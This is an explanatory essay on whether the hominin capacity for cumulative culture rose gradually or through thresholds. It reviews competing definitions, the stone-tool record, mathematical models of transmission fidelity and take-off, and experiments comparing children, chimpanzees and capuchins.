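# Did the hominin capacity for cumulative culture rise gradually or through thresholds?

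## What is cumulative culture, and what would count as a threshold?

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people learn from one another, modify and keep over generations. Humans depend on it more than any other animal does. A bow, a loaf of bread and a geometric proof all build on work by many people who never met. Researchers disagree about how the ability to accumulate knowledge this way arose in the hominins, the members of the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos roughly 6 million years ago. Some think it grew smoothly over the 3.3 million years for which stone tools survive. Others think it passed one or more thresholds, at which a small further gain in ability led to a different kind of long-run outcome. The evidence is thin and researchers define cumulative culture differently, so their dates for its origin range from well over a million years ago to a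 few hundred thousand. Some people who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) cite this history as a precedent for sudden or gradual gains in ability.

### Culture and the ratchet

Social learning is learning that is helped by watching others or by contact with things they have made. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (Borg, Buskell and colleagues, 2022) adopts a minimal definition of culture as information that passes between individuals through social learning. Many animals have culture in this sense. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) gives the example of meerkat pups, which learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced. The habit spreads, but no meerkat improves on it.

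The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 for a process they thought was unique to humans, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026). In Tomasello's account, someone invents a crude version of a tool or practice. A later user improves it, and others adopt the improved version, perhaps without change for many generations, until someone improves it again. He compared this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. The "ratchet effect" means that an improvement is kept until the next one is added to it.

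A ratchet can fail because no one makes improvements, or because learners copy too badly to preserve them. According to O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, it can also fail if individuals learn from others only when they have no solution of their own, because those who already have an adequate technique won't adopt a better one. They read the evidence on chimpanzees as showing this pattern of learning.

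### Competing definitions

Mesoudi and Thornton compared definitions of cumulative culture and found four conditions common to all: an individual changes a behaviour, others learn the changed behaviour socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, producing successive improvements. Better performance means more of what learners want from the behaviour, such as a sharper blade or a shorter route. These core criteria are not very demanding. Homing pigeons met them in an experiment where researchers repeatedly replaced experienced birds with naive ones and the flight path grew shorter.

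Mesoudi and Thornton add five extended criteria, which they find only in humans. Techniques come to depend on earlier techniques, as calculus depends on arithmetic. One line of tools splits into several; the bow and the spear-thrower, for instance, are two ways to launch a projectile. Separate lines recombine. A device is put to a new use, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on the kind of iron hinge already used for cathedral doors. And an invention can create a new problem worth solving, as cars made it worthwhile to improve rubber tyres. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that only these extended criteria account for the ecological success of humans.

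A stricter definition, which goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1996), limits cumulative culture to behaviours that "no single human individual could invent on their own". Schofield, McGrew and colleagues (2018) report in *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* that no other species passed when Dean and colleagues applied a test of this kind, mostly to primates. The "zone of latent solutions" is based on the same idea and refers to the behaviours that individuals of a species can invent without copying the know-how.

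The strict definition is hard to apply because researchers cannot raise a person without culture and see what they invent in a lifetime. Laboratory volunteers bring a great deal of inherited knowledge with them and stay for only a few hours. Mesoudi and Thornton prefer to measure "learnability", the probability that a naive individual discovers a trait alone or the time it takes. Learnability varies continuously and has no natural boundary, so any date for when hominins crossed a threshold depends on where the researcher sets it.

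Buskell and Tennie (2021), in *Mere Recurrence and Cumulative Culture at the Margins*, drop the requirement of improvement. Their minimal definition requires only that learners retain modifications, and that they do so by copying know-how, the form of the behaviour itself. Borg and colleagues, who include Buskell and Tennie, favour this definition because it fits evolutionary theory better, since traditions, like genes, can accumulate neutral or harmful changes. The definition still excludes cases where each learner works out the behaviour afresh, prompted by seeing others or the tools they leave behind. The behaviour then recurs in every generation without anyone copying it, and Buskell and Tennie accept that such recurrence is hard to distinguish from cumulative culture.

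Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, instead distinguishes two types of improvement. Type I accumulation refines a trait that exploits a fixed set of natural phenomena, which here means reliable physical, chemical or biological effects, such as the ability of a hard edge to slice softer material. This refinement slows and eventually stops as the trait nears its best possible form. Type II accumulation adds a new effect, which allows further refinement.

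The distinction between Type I and Type II accumulation also matters for the strict definition. In one experiment that Derex discusses, people tuned a wheel by sliding weights along its four spokes. The wheel had 20,736 possible settings, so a beginner had a small but real chance of finding the best one on the first try. But a person who has never seen a bow has no reason to carry out the long and tiring series of steps needed to make one, and Derex puts the probability of making one by chance at "effectively 0". On this argument, only Type II accumulation can produce something that no individual could in principle have reached alone.

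Researchers have not agreed on a definition of cumulative culture. In an encyclopedia entry, Derex attributes part of the dispute over whether animals have it to the lack of a consistent definition, and notes that some researchers now prefer to ask whether a culture is open-ended, meaning that it can keep generating new and more varied products.

### When did the spear become cumulative?

Derex uses the spear to show how the two types alternate, and the example also shows how much the date depends on the choice of definition. Chimpanzees bite the ends of branches to make crude spears for hunting bushbabies, which are small primates. If a group kept refining its biting, the spears would get sharper for a time and then stop improving, because biting leaves the fibres crushed and damp however skilled the maker. Trimming the tip with a stone flake keeps the fibres dry and stiff, so refinement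 can resume until the point is so fine that it breaks. Heat treatment, which changes the properties of the wood, and stone points attached with adhesive each raise the limit again.

Under the core criteria, the bitten spear would count as cumulative culture once a group had passed on a few successive improvements. That could have happened before anyone flaked a stone, but archaeologists could not confirm it because sticks that old do not survive. Buskell and Tennie's definition allows an equally early date, but the date depends instead on whether the young copied the biting technique or only saw sharp sticks and worked out their own way to make them.

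Derex's Type II begins with the flake-cut spear, which adds the cutting power of a stone edge. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known flakes to about 3.3 million years ago, but the oldest evidence of wooden spears it lists is only about 400,000 years old. Recruiting one effect like this proves little, however, because Derex allows that animals can chain a few effects together through lucky accidents and simple reward. For example, a chimpanzee that already cracks nuts may find that they crack more easily on a hard surface.

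Using the strict definition, O'Madagain and Tomasello identify the stone-tipped spear as the earliest evidence of cumulative culture and place it in the Middle Pleistocene, which they date to roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. One reason they choose the spear is that learners could hardly master gluing stone to wood by watching alone. Paige and Perreault (2024) reach a compatible date without using spears. They compared the complexity of stone tool-making with what seems achievable without cumulative culture, and found that it was significantly higher only after about 600,000 years ago. The earliest and latest of these answers are more than 2.5 million years apart, and none of that difference comes from disagreement about a find.

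### Capacity, stock and rate

Much of the remaining confusion comes from treating the ability of individuals and the achievements of groups as the same thing. Here, capacity means what individuals of a species can learn from others, retain and improve, whether or not their circumstances allow them to demonstrate it. The stock of knowledge is the skills and know-how that a population holds at a given time, and the rate is how fast that stock grows.

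The capacity for cumulative culture and the stock of cultural knowledge can change independently. Boyd and Richerson pointed out that the same human brain lets the !Kung San live in the Kalahari desert and the Inuit live on the Arctic tundra, with very different stocks of knowledge. A stock can also shrink while capacity stays the same. Derex's encyclopedia entry cites Tasmania, where people lost complex tools, probably because demographic changes made them harder to pass on.

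The rate is also hard to judge, because steady proportional growth looks sudden on an ordinary graph. If an imaginary stock doubled every 300,000 years, it would double eleven times over 3.3 million years and end up 2,048 times its original size, with half of the final total added in the last 300,000 years. A graph of it would show a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even though the growth rate never changed.

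Capacity is difficult to measure even in living animals. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains that cumulative culture develops in groups through repeated transmission, so tests on individuals can only assess it indirectly, and that a population may have the capacity while something else limits its expression. Capacity is also not wholly biological. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, argue that ways of learning and teaching can change without any genetic change. A community that finds a better way to teach raises its transmission fidelity, the probability or accuracy with which a learner acquires a skill from others. The new method is part of the community's cultural stock, but it also increases what each child can learn.

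For extinct hominins, archaeologists have only the durable part of the cultural stock. Stone lasts, but wood, hide, fibre and plant poison mostly rot, and nobody can dig up a gesture or a tracking skill. A tool therefore shows that its makers had at least the capacity it required, but the absence of a tool is only weak evidence that they lacked that capacity. Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Stibbard-Hawkes on present-day African foragers, who have fully modern minds but whose symbolic objects may leave few lasting traces because the foragers move often and work in perishable materials. Poor preservation does not explain every gap, though. Colagè and d'Errico also cite Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether the rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was merely an effect of preservation and concluded that it was real.

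### The tools and their makers

Most of the dates below come from Key's review of the African record.

- About 3.3 million years ago, Lomekwi 3 in Kenya. The makers struck sharp flakes more than 10 centimetres long from large stones. Researchers usually credit *Kenyanthropus platyops* or *Australopithecus afarensis*, both small-brained hominins.
- From about 2.9 million years ago, the Oldowan. The maker held a stone core in one hand and knocked simple flakes off it with a hammerstone in the other. Up to 15 hominin species overlap with it in time. Early members of our own genus, *Homo*, are the favourites, but excavators at the oldest site, Nyayanga in Kenya, found teeth of the heavy-jawed *Paranthropus*.
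- From about 1.8 million to about 250,000 years ago, the Acheulean. The maker flaked a large piece of stone on both faces to produce a long-edged tool such as a handaxe. *Homo erectus* made the earlier ones and larger-brained populations of *Homo* the later ones.
- From about 320,000 to 280,000 years ago, Levallois flaking in South Africa and Kenya. The maker first shaped the surface of the core, so that one further blow freed a flake of planned shape.
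- From about 300,000 years ago, the Middle Stone Age, the African period associated mainly with *Homo sapiens*. Makers struck points and blades from prepared cores in place of handaxes, and fixed some of them to handles or shafts.
- From roughly 50,000 years ago, the later Palaeolithic (the Later Stone Age in Africa, the Upper Palaeolithic in Eurasia). Makers struck narrow blades and very small ones from stone, often to set into handles, and carved bone and antler.

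The boundaries are less sharp than such a list suggests. Southern African knappers were preparing cores to yield large planned flakes by about 900,000 years ago, long before Levallois proper. Key also uses a statistical method to estimate true starting dates from the spacing of known sites. He puts the origin of the Oldowan between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago, which could place Lomekwi 3 within the Oldowan and remove the apparent first step in the sequence. Including Lomekwi 3 moves the estimated origin of flaked tools in general back to about 3.9 million years ago. Key warns that these figures are more precise than the site dates behind them.

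### Thresholds and four possible histories

A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a small further change leads to a qualitatively different long-run outcome. For example, an outbreak dies out if each patient infects 0.9 others on average, but can keep growing if each infects 1.1. A skill might behave the same way, depending on how many pupils successfully learn it from each person who knows it.

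A gradual rise can also cross a threshold set by a definition. Suppose the complexity of tools had risen by the same tiny amount every century. In some century it would still have passed the level that one inventor could reach alone, and a researcher using the strict definition would date the origin of cumulative culture to that century, even if nothing unusual happened then. Paige and Perreault's date of 600,000 years ago, taken alone, is compatible with such a steady rise.

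A step in the record, meaning a change that is large and fast compared with the change before and after it, is better evidence but still ambiguous. Researchers have attributed bursts in the stone tool record to sudden environmental change, rapid change in minds or bodies, or one population replacing another. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) presents a model that produces rare bursts and long quiet spells without any of these causes, because some inventions make others possible. Derex expects Type II accumulation to follow the same pattern. Control of fire, for instance, leads to many more new techniques, such as cooking, hardening wood and making adhesives, than a probing stick does.

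The capacity itself has four possible histories. In the first, it grew smoothly and the stock of knowledge rose alongside it. Key describes the transitions between species and between technologies as gradual and overlapping, which fits this history best. In the second, the capacity grew smoothly, but the stock began to build up only once the capacity passed some critical value. Joseph Henrich argues for something close to this. In his account, a combination of cognitive, social and ecological factors carried human ancestors into cumulative cultural evolution well over a million years ago. To get there, they had to cross a "fitness valley", where the intermediate forms of a trait do more harm than good.

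Alternatively, the capacity itself may have changed suddenly, for example through a genetic change that reorganised the brain, or it may have changed in several steps. O'Madagain and Tomasello propose a sequence in which deliberate teaching came first, then shared norms and language, then the habit of giving reasons. Migliano and Vinicius, in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, also describe a stepwise transition, from an ape-like way of life to that of hunter-gatherers.

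| History | Living apes | Tool record | Fossils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | The human abilities in weaker form, with some modest accumulation | Small improvements throughout, with apparent jumps shrinking as new sites turn up | Gradual change in brain and hand, in parallel with the tools |
| Smooth growth past a threshold | The same abilities, too weak to sustain accumulation | Long stasis (little directional change), then a lasting upturn | Gradual change, with no jump just before the upturn |
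| Sudden change in capacity | Some necessary ability missing altogether | Long stasis, then an upturn across many techniques | An abrupt change in anatomy or genes at or shortly before the upturn |
| Several steps | Some of the necessary abilities present and others missing | Several upturns with plateaus between them | Several bursts of change, each close to an upturn |

No single kind of evidence settles the question. A sudden change in capacity and a smooth rise past a threshold would leave much the same tools behind, so the evidence that could distinguish them has to come from apes, fossils and genes. Fossils are of limited help because the brain's internal wiring can change without changing the shape of the skull. Dating is also difficult. If archaeologists can place an upturn only to within 100,000 years, that range covers about 4,000 generations of 25 years each, which is enough time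 for a gradual change to finish and still look abrupt. The threshold history is plausible only if a small gain in ability can produce a large and lasting rise in the stock of knowledge, which is a question for mathematical models.

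## Can a gradual change in ability cause a sudden take-off in culture?

In several mathematical models, a gradual change in ability can cause a sudden take-off in culture, but the quantity that jumps differs between models. Other models produce sudden bursts of culture while ability stays constant. Nobody can measure the models' parameters in extinct hominins, so the models only narrow down which histories were possible.

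### When does a skill survive?

If everyone who can make a fishing trap has two potential learners, and each learner picks up the skill with a probability of 0.45, each trap-maker leaves 0.9 new trap-makers on average. Their number then falls by a tenth every generation, and the skill dies out. If the probability is 0.55, the average is 1.1 and a rare skill spreads. It stops spreading once many learners have two teachers who know it, because the second lesson adds nothing for a learner who has already succeeded.

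Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, derived the same condition from the learner's side. In their model, each learner makes one attempt with each of *k* randomly chosen members of the previous generation. If that person has the skill, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the transmission fidelity. When a fraction *x* of the older generation has the skill, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − *px*, so a fraction 1 − (1 − *px*)ᵏ of the next generation acquires it. For small *x* this is roughly *kpx*, so a rare skill spreads only if *kp* exceeds 1. Fidelity must therefore exceed 0.5 if each learner has two teachers, and the skill always declines if each has only one, since no population copies perfectly.

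Survival benefits and reinvention do little to sustain a skill that each learner can copy from only one person. Enquist and colleagues calculated that, at a copying fidelity of 0.9, the skill would have to lengthen its users' survival by more than 11% to persist, and by 111% to reach nine-tenths of the population. Reinvention could keep the skill that common only if 47% of the learners who failed to copy it discovered it alone, and copying would then explain little about why it was common.

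The share of people with the skill rises continuously once copying fidelity, *p*, passes the threshold. With two teachers it settles at (2*p* − 1)/*p*², which is 8% for a fidelity of 0.51, 33% for 0.55 and 56% for 0.60. The lifetime of the skill changes much more sharply. In simulated groups of 30 to 100 individuals, small increases in fidelity turned short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones, and the change was steeper in larger groups. People have more opportunities to improve a skill that lasts longer. This link between fidelity, lifetime and improvement was missing from Tomasello's argument that accurate copying explains the ratchet.

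The model follows one skill at a time, but fidelity surely differs between skills. A steady improvement in learning would push easy skills past the threshold first and hard ones much later, so the total stock of skills could still grow smoothly.

The model does not depend on how learners acquire the skill. Claidière and Sperber (2009), in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, reviewed experiments in which chimpanzees and other animals passed behaviours along a chain, and concluded that imitation is not faithful enough to keep traditions stable. This undermines the model only if imitation is the only way to copy a skill accurately. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that copying through trial and error may be more robust than precise imitation, because real conditions vary from one attempt to the next.

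### When does the stock keep growing?

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a whole repertoire of traits. Each group starts with two of ten possible simple traits and goes through 5,000 events. In each event, the group invents another simple trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. The loss rate stands in for fidelity, because skills that people copy well last longer. Complex culture appeared only when losses made up at most half of the events, with a large jump as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

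The position of this threshold follows partly from the model's design. The probabilities of the four events add up to 1, so a loss rate above 0.5 means that the group loses traits faster than it gains them. Fewer losses also automatically mean more creativity in this set-up, so Lewis and Laland ran further simulations in which the rates varied independently. Loss was still the most important factor. In the main simulations, the loss rate on its own explained 75% of the variation in their overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for combination. Invention from scratch had no significant effect.

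Laboratory experiments have found effects in the same direction. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers modify and pass on things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements accumulate more readily when the volunteers can teach or talk, and in larger or partially connected groups. But all the volunteers have the modern human capacity, so these experiments can't locate a threshold that hominins might have crossed. Lewis and Laland couldn't place other species above or below their own threshold either, because in 2012 they knew of no estimates of typical fidelity in different species.

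A simple equation makes the role of each process clearer. Let *n* be the number of traits in the stock. Each generation it changes by

*g* + (*d* − *m*)*n*

where *g* is the number of traits that people invent independently, *d* is the number of new traits that each existing trait gives rise to, and *m* is the fraction of traits that the population loses.

If *g* = 1 and *m* = 0.10, the stock settles at 20 traits when *d* = 0.05, because one independent invention and one derived trait then offset two losses. At *d* = 0.09 it settles at 100. At *d* = 0.11 gains exceed losses however large the stock becomes, so it grows without limit. Raising *d* from 0.05 to 0.09 thus multiplies the stock by five, and raising it by another 0.02 removes the limit on its size.

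Good retention alone cannot cause a take-off. If *d* = 0, a population that never forgot anything would still add only one trait per generation. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) likewise found that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth, and that existing culture must also make people more creative. Two of Lewis and Laland's simulations are consistent with this. In both, the loss rate was 0.4 and events became more frequent as the culture grew. The number of traits levelled off when combination and modification together made up 0.3 of events, but grew exponentially when they made up 0.5.

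So a smooth rise in ability can produce an abrupt upturn in culture. Suppose *d* rises at a constant rate from 0.05 to 0.11 over a million years, with *g* and *m* as before and 25 years to a generation. The stock of traits starts at 20 and reaches only about 290 after some 780,000 years. It passes 1,000 about 50,000 years later, when *d* equals *m*, and reaches roughly 40,000 after another 50,000 years. Although *d* rose by the same 0.003 in each of those last two intervals, an archaeologist who saw only the tools might well conclude that the makers' brains had suddenly changed.

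Crossing a threshold can also look gradual. If *d* stopped rising when it exceeded *m* by 0.0001, the growth term would take about 6,900 generations, or some 170,000 years, to double the stock. If the stock started at 100 traits, independent invention would add more to it than the growth term until it reached 10,000, which would also take about 170,000 years. A graph of that period would curve upwards only gently, although the population had already passed from limited to unlimited growth. How sudden the change looks in the record depends on how far and how fast *d* moves beyond *m*.

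In this model, the stock and its growth rate take off while capacity changes smoothly. The take-off can happen even if capacity stays the same, because *d* and *m* also depend on circumstances. For example, a larger population may lose fewer skills even if nobody learns any better, which is the idea behind Henrich's population-size model.

### Why is this kind of learning rare?

The equation takes the ability to learn as given. Boyd and Richerson (1996) asked why so few species have evolved enough of this ability for cumulative culture. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) summarises Boyd and Richerson's argument. Simple forms of social learning, such as feeding where others feed, can maintain different traditions in different groups, but cumulative culture needs observational learning, the ability to learn a behaviour by watching someone perform it.

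That ability requires brain tissue and time, and its benefit depends on what others know. Suppose this burden lowers an individual's fitness by as much as three useful skills would raise it. The first individual born with the ability lives among others who know only what anyone could work out alone, so it bears the full burden and gains almost nothing. If the ability were already common, and the population had accumulated twenty skills that no individual could work out alone, the benefit would far outweigh the burden. Natural selection therefore favours the ability where it is common and removes it where it is rare, which creates the fitness valley that Henrich describes. If a population somehow got across, both its capacity and its stock of skills would grow, since growth in each would now favour growth in the other.

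There are several possible ways around the barrier. Individual creativity may have increased first. Enquist and colleagues (2008) suggest that a population of creative individuals might know enough to make copying worthwhile. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that competition within groups may have sharpened the ability to work out what others are thinking, which learners later used. They also found that the valley is shallower in populations that already do some social learning.

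Early accumulation may not have needed any special ability either. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* cites experiments in which volunteers made cumulative improvements by learning from finished products alone. On this evidence, it argues that rudimentary cumulative culture more plausibly came before specialised teaching and favoured its evolution. But the volunteers were modern humans, so the experiments show only that teaching is unnecessary for people who are already good at learning.

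Some of these routes may be open to few species. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) models accurate and inaccurate copying separately. Inaccurate copying evolves where individual learning is burdensome and infrequent, and it does better when traits are simple and problems are easy. Accurate copying may require conditions that are harder to meet, which would explain why many animals learn from one another but few accumulate culture. The valley may have been deep for most species but shallow for early hominins, in which case hominins could still have crossed it gradually.

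### Brains that grow with knowledge

To see how brains and knowledge might evolve together, Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups that each began with ten individuals. A larger brain raises an individual's risk of death but can hold more knowledge, which lowers that risk and allows the group to grow. The young learn from a parent or by themselves. They may then learn a second time, and natural selection can favour using this stage to copy the most knowledgeable members of the parents' generation. Each simulation ran for 200,000 generations, or 5 to 6 million years.

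Most populations came to depend mainly on individual learning. Under a narrow range of conditions, a feedback loop began in which more knowledge made the benefits of larger brains outweigh their drawbacks, and larger brains and groups could hold more knowledge. The populations where this happened ended up relying almost entirely on social learning. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a population's culture as cumulative if an individual learning alone had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the population's average level of knowledge.

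Fidelity in this model is the average proportion of another individual's knowledge that a learner acquires. In simulations that began with social learners, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved across a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 0.85. In those that began with individual learners, which is more realistic, the threshold was close to 1. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the model against social learning and may have exaggerated this result. Their figures can't be compared with the 0.5 in the trap-making example, which is the probability of acquiring one skill from one person.

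Besides fidelity, a take-off depended on ancestors who were already good at learning on their own and an environment that rewarded knowledge well. It also depended on knowledgeable individuals having only slightly more offspring than others. If they had many more, selection favoured large-brained individual learners, and the population lost the variation in social learning that it needed to change course.

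The model keeps fidelity fixed throughout each simulation, so its results compare populations with different fidelities and don't show what happens when one population's fidelity slowly improves. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that evolution would raise fidelity if the model allowed it. If they are right, capacity and stock would accelerate together over many generations, and the fossil record should show brains growing over the same period in which tools improved.

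### A network of thoughts

In *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, Gabora and Steel (2017) place the threshold inside the individual mind. They borrow a model of the origin of life, in which molecules speed up the reactions that form other molecules until the whole set sustains itself. In their version, memories and ideas replace the molecules, and one idea bringing another to mind replaces a reaction.

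In their account, early hominins moved from one thought to another mainly when something around them changed. As brains grew, they stored memories in more detail. Detailed memories are more likely to share a feature, so one memory became more likely to evoke another. Trains of thought are short and few until the rate of association passes a critical level, after which they last longer and produce new ideas. These ideas enter memory and provide material for further trains of thought. The mathematics resembles that of the fishing trap, in that a chain can continue if each thought leads to more than one other on average.

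Gabora and Steel (2020), in *Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution*, compare this to adding links at random between points. At first the links form only small clusters, but past a certain ratio of links to points, most of the clusters merge into one. With 1,000 points, a giant cluster begins to form at about 500 links. In this model, capacity jumps even though brain size and the detail of memory increase gradually.

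Gabora and Steel place the transition in *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about 25% larger than the earlier *Homo habilis*'s. That date does not follow from their mathematics, and nobody has measured the rate of association in any hominin or shown that a 25% larger brain would raise that rate past the critical value. The long stasis after the first handaxes is also a problem for this date, because we might expect a mind newly capable of open-ended invention to invent more. Gabora and Steel treat the stasis as a mystery that their approach may help to solve.

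### Bursts without any gain in ability

In the model by Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, some inventions make others possible, so culture can take off suddenly without any change in the mind. Suppose a key invention such as the control of fire arrives by luck about once in 4,000 generations and makes ten others possible, which people find within 200 generations. The number of cultural traits would stay flat for around 100,000 years, rise by eleven within 5,000 years and flatten out again. Capacity would be constant throughout, and the growth rate would rise only during the burst.

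A culture can also change suddenly without growing. Pascual, Aguirre and colleagues (2019), in *Epistasis between cultural traits drives paradigm shifts in cultural evolution*, modelled people with six yes-or-no traits who tend to adopt changes that fit with their other traits. A slow, slight change in outside conditions produced a smooth cultural response when the traits did not affect one another, but when they did, the population could keep its old combination for a long time and then switch abruptly. In one simulation, five of the six traits changed, and the old culture did not return when the outside change was reversed. Archaeologists could mistake such a replacement for a sudden rise in ability.

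Luck plays a larger part in the model that Winters and Charbonneau (2025) present in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*. They represent a society's technology as a string of ones and zeros, and its needs, problems and goals as another. The closer the match between the strings, the more effective the technology. If both have length *L* and match to a degree *E*, the society produces *L*(2*E* − 1) units of resources. At a match of 0.8, strings of ten digits yield 6 units and strings of a hundred digits yield 60. Any match below 0.5 leaves a deficit. The society uses resources to try to add, remove or alter a digit in either string. It adopts some changes at random and others only when they improve the match.

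About 98% of the simulated societies ran out of resources. If they adopted too many random changes, their technology matched their needs less and less. If they adopted almost none, most of the survivors never got beyond very short strings. Between these extremes, a minority crossed a critical threshold into open-ended growth. Longer strings produced more resources, which allowed more attempts at change, so growth could speed up. Even with the settings most favorable to survival, only about 11% lasted the full 10,000 generations.

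The rate of change jumps in this model, and Winters and Charbonneau think the most plausible route to such a jump is a gradual increase in how strongly societies select useful changes to both their technology and their goals. But societies with identical settings ended up very differently, so a take-off need not coincide with any change in capacity. The model leaves out trade, war and migration between societies, any of which might rescue a failing society or spread a successful technology.

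### Which data could distinguish the models?

| Model | What jumps | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of skills (Enquist and colleagues) | Lifetime of each skill | Fidelity just below the threshold in apes and above it in people; early techniques that keep disappearing |
| Accumulation (Lewis and Laland, and the equation) | Growth rate, then stock | A lasting upturn in which new tools build on old ones, with no jump in anatomy |
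| Brain-culture feedback (Muthukrishna and colleagues) | Capacity and stock together | Brain growth and tool complexity that speed up over the same period |
| Network of thoughts (Gabora and Steel) | Capacity | Unrelated techniques that improve together soon after brains pass a certain size |
| Key inventions (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman) | Stock, in bursts | Clusters of related techniques after one invention, then a plateau |
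| Open-ended growth (Winters and Charbonneau) | Rate of change | Many local starts and collapses before lasting growth |

We can distinguish some of these explanations more easily than others using stone tools. A burst that follows a key invention should die away, whereas growth past the accumulation threshold should continue, so we could tell them apart with a long enough record. Accumulation would be harder to distinguish from a network transition, since both should improve many techniques. A collapse may also look the same as a gap between excavated sites.

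Researchers can measure whether living apes copy skills they could not invent themselves, and how reliably they do so. This is a more direct test of whether a modest gain in copying accuracy could have started cumulative culture in hominins.

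## Can apes and monkeys learn what they could not invent?

In one experiment, chimpanzees learned from a trained companion how to work a box that none of them had solved in three months of trying. This suggests that apes can learn some things they could not easily invent. But no experiment has yet shown apes improving a skill of this kind, passing the improvement on and then improving it again.

If humans and chimpanzees share an ability, both probably inherited it from their last common ancestor. Hominins would then have started with that ability and had less to evolve. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* (2022) applies this reasoning to cumulative culture. The inference can fail because chimpanzees have also evolved since the two lineages split, and may have gained or lost abilities independently.

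### Inventing the same thing again

Tomasello argued that apes lack the ratchet. In his account, human learners pay close attention to others' actions, while teaching, cooperation and pressure to conform keep improvements from being lost. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (2025) describes the contrast as one between imitation and emulation. An imitator copies the technique, whereas an emulator watches what a tool does, such as a stone breaking a shell, and works out its own grip and swing by trial and error. Emulation is a sensible way to learn simple tool use, but it loses any detail of technique that the learner would not rediscover.

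In 2009 Claudio Tennie and his colleagues proposed that ape cultures consist largely or solely of "latent solutions", behaviours that each ape can invent for itself. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues stress in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (2020) that apes still learn a lot from one another. A young chimpanzee may learn where the food is and which objects to handle, and this makes it much more likely to discover the right technique, but on their hypothesis it doesn't copy the know-how.

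They illustrate this with two party games. In the telephone game, players whisper a sentence along a line, and copying errors soon turn "The fox jumps over the fence" into nonsense. In their alternative, each player only taps the next on the shoulder, and a separate helper then whispers the original sentence to that player. Everyone ends up with nearly the same sentence, although no player copied it from another. Tennie and colleagues think ape traditions work like the second game. Seeing another ape at work acts like the tap, prompting an ape to invent the behavior for itself. Such a tradition can last a very long time, but it cannot build up improvements.

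Researchers can test the hypothesis by giving the necessary materials to animals that have never seen the behaviour. If the animals invent it, copying is not needed to explain why wild apes do it. Animals have invented several well-known behaviours this way. In *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* (2017), captive chimpanzees invented a way of scooping with sticks that wild chimpanzees use. Gorillas fold stinging nettles before eating them, and *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* (2023) recounts that naive gorillas invented similar methods. Some researchers had treated the folding as a clear case of copying until then.

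Tennie's group also tested copying directly. Chimpanzees had to raise a peanut within reach by adding water to a tube. Some saw a demonstrator spit water into the tube and others saw water poured from a bottle, but both groups then spat at similar rates. In another test, gorillas, orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees saw how to make and use a loop of bendy material. None of them copied the loop or its use.

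The archaeology of nut cracking also fits the hypothesis. Chimpanzee tools from 4,300 years ago imply the same nut-cracking method that chimpanzees use today. If chimpanzees had copied the method from each other, copying errors alone should have changed it somewhat. Tennie and colleagues accept that this isn't conclusive. A method can also stay the same because it is hard to improve, which is probably why people still use a bone tool for working hides similar to one Neanderthals made. The same may be true of hitting a nut with a stone.

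Success by naive animals shows that copying is unnecessary, but failure is weaker evidence that copying is necessary, because researchers may have tested too few animals or the animals may have been bored.

### A puzzle box in three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave the same kind of puzzle box to children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Sliding a door released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better reward, and then turning a dial gave access to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

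| | Tested | Time with the box | Reached the third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 and 4 | 35, in eight groups | 2.5 hours | 15 |
| Chimpanzees without a trained model | 33, in four groups | 30 hours per group | 1 |
| Capuchins | One group, of 22 and then 18, over two years | 53 hours | 0 |

Dean and colleagues also trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to perform all three stages, but this made little difference. Kevin Laland, one of the researchers, says in Live Science's *Why Chimps Didn't Invent Computers* that other chimpanzees didn't imitate the one untrained chimpanzee who reached the third stage either.

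The children taught one another, always with words ("push that button there"), and gave away 215 of their stickers. They also tended to repeat the action they had just seen. Dean and colleagues never saw the animals give each other food voluntarily, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than the young took it from them. All 15 children who reached the third stage had some kind of help, and none of the 11 children without help reached it. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were directly responsible for the children's success.

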